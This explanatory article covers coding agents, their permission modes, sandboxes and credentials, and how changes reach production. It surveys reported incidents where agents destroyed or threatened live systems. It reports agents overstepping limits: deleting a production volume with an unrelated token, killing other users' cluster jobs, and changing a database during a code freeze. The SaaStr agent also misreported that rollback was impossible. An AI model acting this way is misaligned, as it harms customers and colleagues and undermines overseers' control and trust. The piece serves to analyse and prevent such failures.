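# Unattended AI agents on production systems, and the case for separate development environments in long sessions

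## Coding agents, environments and how a change reaches users

A coding agent is a language model that can act on a computer as well as write text. An engineer gives it a task in ordinary language, for example "find out why the discount code fails", and the agent reads the source code, edits files, runs programs and reads the output. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, as well as the open-source agents OpenHands, Aider and OpenCode. Companies increasingly use coding agents to operate software as well as to write it, as Ji, Zhang and colleagues report in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026). The agents roll back releases, silence alerts and revoke access rights, often on systems that customers are using at the time, and some have deleted live databases.

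### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot open a file or contact a server. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, runs the model's commands, holds its permissions and returns the results. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, uses the formula "agent = model + harness". Claude Code and Codex are, strictly speaking, harnesses.

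Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, goes through the steps for Codex, and the other products work in much the same way:

1. The harness puts together a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the tools that the model may use, a description of the folder in which the agent works, and the engineer's request.
2. The model reads the prompt and either writes a closing message to the engineer or proposes a tool call. A tool call is a structured request to run a command, edit a file or contact another program (an API call).
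3. The harness carries out the tool call, if its settings permit, and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
4. The model reads the longer prompt and proposes its next step.

This goes on until the model writes a closing message instead of another tool call. Nothing outside the model changes until the harness carries out a call, so the harness is the natural place to refuse an action or ask a person about it first.

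Bolin defines a turn as everything between a request and the closing message, and notes that a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. A session is one continuous run of the agent on a task, from the first instruction to the last action, and may include several turns. The prompt grows during a session, and in a long one it eventually approaches the limit of what the model can process at once. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version. Seven of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined do something similar.

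Session length therefore depends largely on configuration. Gemini CLI limits sessions to 100 turns by default, and Hermes, an open-source agent, allows 90 rounds of the loop per request. OpenCode sets no limit by default, and Pi, a deliberately small agent, has none by design.

A coding agent's software can be very simple. Mini-SWE-Agent, built for research, has about 100 lines of code and gives the model one tool, a shell. Claude Code has 43 tools, including a shell, which is the most important one for what follows.

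### What a shell and a credential permit

A shell is a program that takes typed commands and passes them to the operating system. A one-line command can list the contents of a folder, erase the folder, install software or shut down a remote rented server. An agent can therefore be useful with a shell as its only tool.

Before an operating system runs a command, it checks the permissions of the user account behind it. When an engineer starts a harness on a laptop, the harness normally runs its commands under the engineer's own account, so the operating system treats them as if the engineer had typed them. As Willison (2025) notes in *Designing agentic loops*, an agent with a shell can therefore do anything that its user could do by running a command. Pi's built-in tools run with all the permissions of the person who started it, and its developers argue that a partial barrier inside the program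 "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary".

Other harnesses run shell commands in a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on what a command can read, write or contact. Codex and Gemini CLI have one for Linux, macOS and Windows, and Claude Code offers one as an option. Aider, OpenCode and Mistral Vibe have none. A sandbox may not cover every tool. Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that the user adds have to enforce their own limits, so a connector to a company database, for example, would run outside the sandbox.

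The user account an agent runs under determines what it can do on that machine. To use a database on another machine, the agent needs a credential, which is a token, password or key that lets its holder act on that system. The database checks only the credential, so it cannot tell whether a person or an agent sent it.

Most credentials are short pieces of text in ordinary places. Some are in a `.env` file in the project folder. Others are in hidden folders that hold cloud keys and SSH keys (for logging in to remote machines), or in environment variables, which the shell passes to the programs it starts. Any command that can read the text can use the credential. Harnesses differ in how much access they give the agent. Gemini CLI removes variables whose names contain words such as TOKEN or SECRET before it runs a command. Claude Code's auto mode by default lets the agent read a `.env` file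 and send each credential to the service it belongs to. The cloud version of Codex makes secrets available during set-up and removes them before the agent starts work, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

A credential's scope is what it permits. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026) evaluates agents that investigate security questions in cloud systems. In its tests, Claude Code and Codex had the cloud provider's command-line program and read-only credentials, so they could inspect live infrastructure but not change it. Willison wanted Claude Code to deploy test versions of an application to Fly.io, a hosting company, and measure how fast they started. He created a separate organisation there for the investigation, gave it a budget of $5, and issued a key that could create or change applications only inside that organisation. A key to a whole company account would have given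 the agent access to the company's live applications.

### From an engineer's branch to the customer

A small web shop might have a discount code that fails when customers type it in lower case. The fix would be one line of code.

The engineer starts a branch, a separate version of the code that she can change without affecting the one her colleagues share. She runs the shop in a development environment, which here is her own laptop with a database of a few invented orders. If she wipes that database by mistake, she loses perhaps ten minutes and nobody else is affected.

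When the repair works, she uploads the branch to a code-hosting service such as GitHub and opens a pull request, a proposal to add her change to the shared version. Automatic tests run on the change. A colleague reads it and comments on particular lines, and she can respond with corrections, which update the pull request. Once the colleague approves, she merges the pull request. According to GitHub, the change then appears on the default branch, the version everybody shares.

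Many companies next install the new version in staging, a copy of the production set-up for final tests. The shop's staging site, which customers aren't meant to see, has its own web address and database. A tester places an order there, using a fake card and typing the discount code in lower case.

Deployment to production comes last. Production is the set of systems and data that real users or other teams depend on. For the shop, this means the servers that answer customers, the database of real orders and the connection to the payment company. In a summary of this way of working, the University of Manchester advises teams to keep everything on the shared branch ready to deploy, and to deploy straight after a merge. A team can also automate deployment so that the merge triggers it.

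The table shows where the shop keeps its things along the way. Real companies differ in the details.

| | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | The engineer's laptop | Servers in the shop's cloud account | Servers in the shop's cloud account |
| Who depends on it | One engineer | The team's testers | Customers, the warehouse, the accountants |
| Database | A few invented orders | Test orders | Every real order |
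| Backups | None | None | A nightly copy in cloud storage |
| Credentials | Test keys in a `.env` file | Staging keys in the deployment system | Live keys in the deployment system and with the engineers who answer emergencies |

The cloud account appears twice in the first row. The shop rents its servers, databases and storage from a cloud provider, and a single account can hold staging, production and the backups together. A credential for the staging database alone gives access only to that database, while an administrator's credential for the account gives access to everything in it, including the backup storage.

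Code is easier to recover than customer data. GitHub keeps the full history of commits (saved changes) and merges even after an engineer deletes a branch, according to Microsoft's *Explore GitHub flow*, so a team can return to an earlier version. That history does not include customers' orders. If somebody deletes this morning's orders from the live database, the shop needs a backup to restore them, and last night's backup does not contain them.

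Tests and review only catch problems in changes that are made through code. An engineer who has the password for the live database can open a shell and change an order directly, without a pull request. She may have a good reason, such as a customer whose parcel has gone missing. But the password may well remain in a file on her laptop. If she starts an agent on the same laptop the next day to fix the discount code in development, the agent can read that file unless something prevents it.

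An agent can also follow the usual process for changing software and do the engineer's part, writing the code on a branch, running the tests and opening the pull request. OpenAI recommends this for Codex and advises users to work on a separate branch, commit often so that they can undo small steps, and review Codex's work as they would any other pull request.

### Permission settings

Before a harness carries out a tool call, it can show the user a permission prompt, which displays the proposed action and waits for an answer. Most harnesses let the user choose how often these prompts appear, from before nearly every action to never.

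Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes for Claude Code. In Manual mode, the agent must ask before doing anything except reading. The `acceptEdits` mode also lets it edit files and run common file commands inside the working folder without asking. In plan mode, the agent explores the code and writes a proposal, and it normally cannot edit the code until the user approves the proposal. In auto mode, a second model called an action classifier reviews actions in place of the person. By default, it blocks production deployments, database migrations (changes to the structure of a database), mass deletion in cloud storage, and merging a pull request that no human has approved. The `dontAsk` mode is for automated scripts and refuses any action that would otherwise cause a prompt. With `bypassPermissions`, nearly everything runs immediately, except for actions such as deleting critical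 folders.

Since version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, interactive sessions in a terminal or in the editor VS Code start in auto mode unless the user or the organisation has chosen otherwise. Earlier versions did so only on some subscription plans.

Codex has two settings that limit what the agent does on its own. The approval policy determines when it must ask the user, and the sandbox mode determines what its commands can do. OpenAI offers three sandbox modes: `read-only`, `workspace-write` (edits and routine commands inside the project folder) and `danger-full-access` (no restrictions). In the usual combination, Codex works freely inside the project folder and asks before it edits anything outside it or uses the network. Users can choose the two settings independently. For example, they can tell Codex never to ask but keep it in `read-only` mode, where it cannot change anything.

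Barbaste and colleagues describe four modes in Gemini CLI: plan, default, auto-edit and "YOLO" ("you only live once"), which approves everything. Willison uses "YOLO" for the equivalent setting in any agent. The table sets roughly comparable settings side by side.

| What the user chooses | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves nearly everything beyond reading | Manual | `read-only` with approval on request | Default |
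| Edits run freely, most other commands need approval | `acceptEdits` | `workspace-write` with the approval policy `untrusted` | Auto-edit |
| A second model reviews in place of the person | Auto | Auto-review | None of the four modes |
| No approval | `bypassPermissions` | Full access without sandbox or approvals | YOLO |

Smaller projects cover the same range. OpenCode allows almost everything inside the project folder by default and prompts the user mainly when a command reaches outside it. Hermes blocks twelve kinds of command, such as erasing a whole disk, even after the user has turned off all prompts. Pi doesn't prompt the user at all unless they add an extension that does so.

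A permission mode determines whether the agent asks before it acts, while the machine, the sandbox and the credentials determine what its actions can reach. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation, which requires a container or a virtual machine for fully unattended runs without prompts. Both separate the agent from the rest of the computer. An engineer who leaves an agent working overnight has therefore chosen what it will ask about, with nobody there to answer, and which systems it can reach, even if she didn't think about the second choice. For the web shop, those systems might be a laptop with ten made-up orders, a staging site, or the live database that records customers' payments.

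## What makes a change production-affecting

A change is production-affecting if its effects reach systems or data that real users or other teams currently depend on. It doesn't matter where someone typed the command or what the machine is called. An engineer at the web shop can use her own laptop to merge a pull request that puts new code in front of customers ten minutes later. She can also log in to a server named `prod-old`, which the shop stopped using last year, and erase it without affecting anyone.

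A program can check a system's name, but the name doesn't always show whether the system is in production. Until an organisation lists its own sensitive systems, the action classifier in Anthropic's Claude Code treats any host or namespace (a labelled section of a cluster) with "prod" or "production" in its name as sensitive. This is a reasonable default for a tool with no information about the company, but it would miss a live database called `orders-2`.

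*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Anthropic, describes a classifier that is instructed to evaluate the real-world impact of an action, not just the text of the command. For example, if an agent writes commands to a file and then runs the file, the classifier should evaluate the file's contents. But a command often doesn't contain the facts that determine its impact. A command to delete storage volume 41 looks the same whether the volume holds ten made-up orders or every real one. The classifier also couldn't see what the agent's earlier look-ups had found, because it received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the results of those calls to keep hostile text away from the classifier.

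### Four tests

To decide whether a change is production-affecting, and how bad a mistake would be, an engineer can ask four questions:

1. Who depends on the thing that changes? Customers count, and so do colleagues on other teams. A database that only one engineer uses isn't production, even if it runs on an expensive server.
2. Can somebody undo the change, and how quickly? Users may be without the system until the undo is complete, so six hours is very different from ten seconds.
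3. What else is coupled to it? Two systems are coupled if a change to one alters the behaviour or contents of the other, for example because they share a disk, a password or a network route.
4. Does version control hold the earlier state, as it does for code?

A change affects production if the system being changed has users, or if it is coupled to another system that does. How much damage a mistake would do depends on how quickly the change can be undone and what is in version control.

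Coupling is probably the easiest to misjudge. An action's blast radius is everything it can damage if it is wrong, and Anthropic lists misjudging the blast radius among the reasons an agent might do something dangerous. For example, the agent might assume that a shared resource is used only for tests, or that a branch is its own when it isn't.

Ji and colleagues distinguished two kinds of task when they tested coding agents on operations work. Some tasks change a bounded object, such as a branch, a build file or an old software package, and a mistake usually damages only that object. Other tasks go through a shared control plane, the machinery that governs many systems at once. Control planes manage things like traffic routing, alerts, quotas and how long a company keeps its logs. If an engineer asks an agent to keep debug logs for a shorter time, and the rule also covers other teams' logs,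 the agent's edit deletes those too. Agents exceeded the scope of the task more often on control planes than on bounded objects.

### Destructive and irreversible actions

People often describe risky actions as destructive or irreversible. Neither word means the same as production-affecting.

The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, lets a tool's maker label it in four ways: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive or only add something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with the outside world. A harness can use these labels to decide when to ask for confirmation, but they don't show who depends on the target. A tool that deletes files is labeled destructive whether the target is a scratch file or the only copy of a shop's product photos. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026)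 rates overwriting a scratch file 0 on a ten-point scale of harm and deleting rows from a production database 7.

An addition can also do more damage than a deletion. Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs on a cluster of machines, has a kind of resource that starts a program on every machine in the cluster. If that program is faulty, it may cause problems for every team on the cluster. Anthropic has the classifier block the creation of these resources by default.

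Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude classified 998,481 tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is less reassuring than it looks, because Claude judged each call separately and had limited information about the systems behind it. Reversible actions can also do harm. If an agent sends an online shop's visitors to an empty server, an engineer can correct the route in a minute, but some of the visitors will have gone elsewhere.

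| Action | Destructive? | Irreversible? | Production-affecting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a scratch file | Yes | Usually | No |
| Send an email from a test account to a tester | No | Yes | No |
| Send customers to an empty server | No | No | Yes |
| Give a contractor administrator rights over the live account | No | The grant isn't, but anything he copies is | Yes |
| Drop a column from the live orders table | Yes | Yes, without a backup | Yes |

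### The same migration in development and production

All figures in this example are invented. The web shop now takes 50 orders a minute around the clock. Its orders table has a column for delivery notes, such as "leave it with the neighbour". An agent tidying up the code finds that the shop's own program no longer uses the column and writes a migration that drops it.

In development, the agent runs the migration on the engineer's database of made-up orders. The engineer then decides she wants the column back. She deletes the database and rebuilds it from seed data, a fixed set of sample records, which takes two minutes and affects nobody else.

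Now suppose the agent runs the migration in production at nine in the morning. The packing program in the warehouse turns out to read the delivery notes, and it stops working. The nightly backup ran at three, and in the six hours since then the shop has taken 6 × 60 × 50 = 18,000 orders that aren't in it. If the engineers restore the backup over the live database, they get the old delivery notes back but lose those orders, most of which customers have already paid for. The shop is also down during the restore. If that takes an hour, the shop misses another 3,000 orders.

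A careful team could instead restore the backup to a separate server and copy only the delivery notes into the live table. That would save all 18,000 orders, but the notes on those orders would still be gone, and the warehouse would have to wait while somebody worked out the procedure. A database that continuously records its changes could lose much less, but the team has to set that up before the accident.

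The migration was in version control, so the shop could revert it and run the reverse migration to restore the column within minutes. But the column would be empty, because the notes were never stored in Git.

### Why mistakes in code are easier to repair

Version control shows an edit to code as a diff, a line-by-line list of what changed, so a colleague can check it and the team can revert it. Anthropic gives this as the reason auto mode lets an agent edit files in the project folder without the classifier checking the edits.

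This only works for committed edits. `git reset --hard` throws away uncommitted work, and Git has no copy of it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code therefore checks for uncommitted work before it runs such a command and passes the result to the classifier.

The effects of changes outside the code are harder to undo, most obviously when the change is to data, as with the delivery notes. Routing changes are usually simple to reverse, but the reversal may not take effect everywhere at once. For example, other computers keep copies of entries from DNS, the internet's directory of which name belongs to which server, for a set time that can be minutes or a day. They continue to use a wrong entry during that time, even after the engineer has corrected the original.

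Access rights are easy to withdraw, but withdrawing them doesn't undo what the holder may have done in the meantime, such as reading the customer list or creating a second key. At Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught the mismatch.

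Infrastructure is somewhere in between. Many teams describe their servers and networks in text files and keep the files in Git, so they can read a diff of each change. If an agent deletes a server by mistake, the team can rebuild it from the description. But a database server rebuilt this way starts out empty.

### Hard cases

At a company that deploys after every merge, a merge is a production-affecting change, even though it happens on GitHub and takes one click. Reverting it redeploys the old version, which is a good remedy if the merge contained only code. But if the merge included the migration above, reverting it does not undo the migration's changes to the data.

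Anthropic's default rules cover part of this. They block unapproved merges and comments that trigger a deployment, such as `/deploy`. But they allow pushes to the default branch, while a push to a side branch called `production` gets closer scrutiny. This is backwards for the web shop, where everything on the default branch goes to customers. An earlier description of the classifier listed direct pushes to the main branch as blocked. A company can still require a person's approval through a permission rule in Claude Code or branch protection on GitHub.

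Staging that shares storage with production is harder to classify because only some changes to it affect production. If the agent changes the colour of a button on the staging site, only testers see it, but if it deletes the shared disk, customers can no longer use the shop. Ticong (2026), in *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*, reports that an agent at PocketOS, which serves rental businesses, deleted a live database volume and its backups.

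A read-only query on a live database changes no data, but it counts as production-affecting if customers feel its effects. For example, if an agent asks for every order the shop has ever taken, joined to every customer, the query can keep the database so busy that new orders time out. Somebody can quickly stop the query, but the failed orders may be lost. Neither a read-only credential nor a read-only label on the tool prevents this, and the Model Context Protocol gives skipping the confirmation as an example of what a harness might do with a read-only tool. There is no sharp line between a heavy query and a light one, but a query that takes a few milliseconds has no effect that a customer could notice and should not count as a change to production.

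Next, suppose the engineer replaces her made-up orders with a copy of the real ones, because the bug only appears there. Changes to the copy are not production-affecting, because the shop carries on and she can make another copy if the agent wipes this one. But two other things can go wrong. First, the agent might send the records to an outside service, and a leak of home addresses can't be undone. This is a disclosure rather than a change, so it needs its own rule. Anthropic separates the two by letting a user clear most destructive actions with a specific request, while its built-in rule against sending sensitive data out has no such exception. Second, the agent might test the order confirmations while the laptop has a working mail service. Real customers would then receive emails about orders they placed months ago, which is a production-affecting change even though it was made from a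 development database.

Terraform, a program that builds cloud infrastructure from text files, keeps a state file that lists the real resources it manages. Its `destroy` command removes the resources on that list, so what it deletes depends on a file that the command doesn't mention. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* concerns DataTalks.Club, which runs an online course platform. After an outdated state file was restored, a Claude Code agent reportedly ran `terraform destroy` and removed the platform's network, load balancers and live database, along with the automatic snapshots, which were coupled to the database and were an obvious way to recover its data. The same command would have been harmless if the state file had listed only test resources. Auto mode's default rules block `terraform destroy` whatever the state file contains. This is crude, but a classifier that reads only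 the command has little other information to use.

A shared research cluster, a pool of machines on which many people run experiments, counts as production because other teams depend on it now, even though it has no customers. In August 2026, Anthropic described an incident on its own systems. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs. It also queued deletions that would have ended AI training jobs in progress on hundreds of GPUs. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

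Anthropic does not say whose jobs these were or what task the agent had. If they all belonged to the person running the session, the loss would have been hers, but that isn't a safe assumption on a shared cluster. A training job can often restart from its last saved checkpoint, and then the team loses the computing time since that checkpoint. The two-sentence account, from the announcement that made auto mode the default, shows that an agent can attempt this but not how often agents do.

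In another case, described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a researcher asked an earlier version of the model to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. Despite specific warnings to be careful, the model ended all similar evaluations by all users. Anthropic also reports a third incident, in which an agent was asked to "cancel my job". It looked through the jobs on the cluster and tried to delete the one with the most similar name.

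The default rules in Anthropic's auto mode decide such cases by ownership. They allow an agent to delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the same session. They block commands on a shared cluster that go beyond the resource the user named, such as one with `--all` that would also affect other people's jobs. Ownership is easier to check than dependence and usually leads to the same decision, but it can fail if a colleague is waiting for the results of a job the agent started.

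## Recorded cases of agents damaging live systems

Between July 2025 and October 2026, the press reported on five cases in which agents damaged live systems or reportedly did so. Some are better documented than others. At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the person who lost the data wrote a detailed account. The account of the case at Amazon Web Services (AWS) comes largely from anonymous employees, and Amazon rejects their explanation. In the most recent case, at a Swedish television channel, it is not certain that an agent was responsible.

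### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its database with Railway, a cloud provider. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes an agent doing a routine task in staging. The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It found a credential that didn't match and, though nobody had asked it to delete anything, tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk.

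The agent needed access to Railway to do this, and it found a token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway's API a single `volumeDelete` request with the volume's ID. Railway carried out the request without asking for confirmation, and the production database was gone in nine seconds. Crane doesn't say whether anyone was watching the session.

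The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, the date on the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, though some sources date it to 25 April. Crane's post, which Cape Argus (2026) dates to 25 April, begins "Yesterday afternoon". Crane also places the deletion on a Friday, the day after 23 April.

On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of them. The most recent backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping the rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some of his newer customers had no account in the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

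Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that PocketOS has all of its data.

The two accounts differ on whether customers can limit what a token allows. Crane writes that they cannot limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource, so every token is effectively a master key. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one for a single project that the customer can restrict to one environment. The token in the file covered the whole account, and he concedes that Railway's set-up process made this the easiest kind to end up with. A token for staging alone would presumably have prevented the deletion, but it would not have worked for managing the live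 service's domains, if that is what Crane needed. None of the three token types Abdelwahab describes is limited to one kind of operation.

They also differ on the backups. Crane cites a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says the request only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters such as the loss of a data centre. Even so, more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything, so any such copies were of little immediate help to rental firms with customers waiting.

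Before the incident, Railway customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in the dashboard, but deletions made through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to API deletions, and it now delays deleting the backups as well. Under this rule, PocketOS could have reversed its Friday afternoon deletion until Sunday afternoon.

Soft-deleting volumes doesn't protect the data inside them from deletion. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, describes losing live data to a database command that removes a group of tables and everything that depends on them. The volume still existed, so there was no volume deletion to undo.

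### The agent's "confession"

Much of the coverage of PocketOS was about what Crane calls the agent's confession. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent listed rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging.

The agent's apology is poor evidence of why it ran the command. A language model continues the text in its prompt. When Crane asked for an explanation, the prompt presumably already contained the rules, the command and the fact that the data was gone. An apology listing the broken rules was a likely continuation regardless of what had led to the command. The model also couldn't look up the computation behind the command, because the session contains only text, which Crane could read too.

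One of the rules the agent quoted prohibits destructive Git commands, such as a forced push, and doesn't mention database volumes. Extending the rule to cover them is sensible, but the agent did so after the deletion, when it was explaining itself.

Parts of the answer could be checked against the session's log, which would show whether the agent had looked up the volume or opened Railway's documentation before it sent the request. Any reasoning the agent wrote before the deletion would also be better evidence than an answer written afterwards, though still not proof. Crane published the answer, the command and his timeline, but not the log. A news item, *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, sensibly advised readers to be skeptical of the details that came from the chatbot.

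### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

On the evening of 26 February 2026, a `terraform destroy` command took down DataTalks.Club's course platform. Alexey Grigorev (2026) describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. He was using Claude Code to move a new project's website to AWS. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added the site to the Terraform set-up that already ran his course platform, against Claude's advice to keep the two separate.

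He gave further details in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. Together the two accounts give this sequence:

1. Grigorev had a new laptop, and Terraform's state file was still on the old one. Without its list of existing resources, Terraform planned to create everything again, about a hundred resources instead of five or six. He had turned off permission prompts, so the agent was already carrying out the plan while he was wondering about the number. He stopped it, but some duplicates already existed.
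2. He told the agent to delete the duplicates and leave production alone. It began to remove them one at a time with AWS's command-line program.
3. Meanwhile he fetched an archive from the old laptop, with the real state file in it, and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, where the old file replaced the current one. He didn't notice.
4. The agent suggested `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to finish the job. This seemed logical to him, since Terraform had created the duplicates, and he let it run.

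Grigorev doesn't describe the credential, but it evidently covered both the new site and the live platform. The deleted database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, and its automatic snapshots had disappeared from his account too.

He upgraded his AWS support plan that night, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. Afterwards he turned on deletion protection, set up backups that don't depend on Terraform and moved the state file to shared storage. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands.

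The live platform was at risk once the old Terraform state file was back in the folder. Before that, with the file missing, Terraform only created duplicates, and a `destroy` should have removed only those. Fortune (2026) attributes the incident to a small set-up mistake on the new laptop and omits the necessary step of restoring the file.

Grigorev was at the computer during this deletion, saw the command and could have stopped it. He didn't know that the command would now have a different effect than it would have had an hour earlier.

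### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, went down for 13 hours in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, had caused the outage. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes and that it decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

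The exact task and command are not public. According to The Decoder, the newspaper found that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which is normally required. The newspaper quotes a senior AWS employee as saying that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

Amazon replied in a statement on its website that the outage was due to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. It called the interruption brief, without giving its length, and said that no customer had contacted it about the outage. Amazon also told CRN (*AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*) that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the involvement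 of AI tools was a coincidence.

These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved, and it told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Its claim about what the role permitted is very likely correct, since AWS checks the role and not who or what is using it. The newspaper's sources describe how those permissions were used. They say Kiro itself chose to delete the environment, whereas a script with the same role would have done so only if somebody had written it to.

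Kiro's default setting doesn't settle much either, because if Kiro normally asks before acting, presumably the engineer had changed the setting or somebody approved the action. Amazon didn't specify which in its statement, and it has an interest in the answer because it sells Kiro. The four people are anonymous, so nobody outside the newspaper can judge how much they saw.

A second incident is harder to assess. The Financial Times reported that Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon AI tool, had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false. A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened in another part of Amazon. In March 2026 the company rejected a separate report about outages on its shopping site. It said that only one of those incidents involved AI tools and that the cause was again a user error, which its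 systems had allowed to have "broader impact than it should have".

### SaaStr, July 2025, and the Swedish television edit

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, made the earliest of the five cases public in posts on X. He was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that offers programming and hosting in the browser. He had declared a code freeze, a period when no changes are allowed. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports that the agent deleted a live database after running unauthorised commands.

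Lemkin said the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent did not have to look for a credential because it was already working on the live database. The agent told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he tried and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from production ones. Lemkin was following the work closely, and his main protection was the instruction not to change anything.

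The evidence for the television case is much weaker. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server deleted the finished season of the Swedish edition of the athletic competition show *The Challenge*. The claim comes from unnamed sources cited by the newspaper Aftonbladet. TV4, which commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. The programme director blamed a failed backup system. The raw footage survived, but the producers have to edit the season again.

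Nobody has said publicly which agent it was, what task it had or what command it ran. Tom's Hardware infers from the agent's file-handling permissions that its role may have included managing files. It also calls the agent unsupervised in its headline, but gives no details of any supervision in the article. The loss of the edit seems well established, but the agent's part in it should count as unconfirmed unless TV4 or the producers publish more.

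### The objection that this is human error

Amazon and TV4 both blame people, and Grigorev writes that the incident was his fault. This explanation is quite plausible, because engineers were destroying live databases long before coding agents existed.

The best-known example is from GitLab, a code-hosting company. On 31 January 2017, an engineer was trying to repair the copying of data from the main database server to a second one. He meant to empty the data folder on the second server but ran the command on the main one. He noticed within seconds, but most of the data was already gone. Several of GitLab's backup methods turned out not to be working. The company recovered from a copy about six hours old, which an engineer happened to have made for another purpose. In its post-mortem, GitLab estimated that it had permanently lost 5,000 comments, 700 new user accounts and changes to about 5,000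 projects.

An even closer comparison is a deletion at Railway on 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A customer with two volumes attached to one database wanted to remove the spare, but used the same API command, `volumeDelete`, on the wrong volume and destroyed the production data. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) writes "I deleted the wrong one" and doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. So Railway knew about this gap before the PocketOS deletion, and a person had already lost data because of it.

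The table separates the weaknesses that existed before the agent started from what the agent contributed. It omits the television case because too little is known about it.

| Case | Weakness already present | What the agent contributed |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | An account-wide token in an ordinary file; instant deletion through the API | Took the token and deleted a volume, though the task called for neither |
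| DataTalks.Club | Two projects in one Terraform set-up; snapshots that disappear with the database | Unpacked the old state file over the current one, then suggested `destroy` |
| AWS Cost Explorer | A role with more permissions than expected; no second approval | Chose to delete and recreate the environment, according to the Financial Times's sources |
| SaaStr | One database for development and live use | Changed it during a freeze, then wrongly said that a rollback was impossible |

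Everything in the middle column is an old access control or backup fault. Companies should have corrected these faults anyway, and Amazon is right that doing so would have prevented or limited the damage whether a person or an agent typed the command.

An old fault can stay harmless for years if nobody triggers it. Crane's token was harmless while people used it for web domains, since a person changing a domain has no reason to send `volumeDelete`. The agent used the token to send that command, which its owner had never considered. GitLab's engineer meant to delete a data folder but did it on the wrong server. At PocketOS, no person had decided to delete anything, so there was no plan for a colleague to check beforehand.

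In the DataTalks.Club case, Grigorev knew that the archive described production but didn't know that the agent had unpacked it. The agent apparently took no account of the contents in its next steps. Grigorev says in the Rootly interview that, working by hand, he would never have put the production state file in that folder and then run `destroy`, because he knows exactly what that does. Two engineers who share a task can make the same mistake, but an agent makes it easier because it carries out many steps while the person is busy with something else.

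Abdelwahab also argues that a person who realises a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. He offers no data for this, and Railway has an interest in blaming the agent. GitLab's engineer did stop quickly, but he is only one example, and he had just seen data being deleted from the wrong server.

It is fair to blame these incidents on human error, since somebody at each company gave the agent its access. But that explanation is less useful for predicting what will go wrong next, because an access token with overly broad permissions is more dangerous when a program that tries out solutions can find it.

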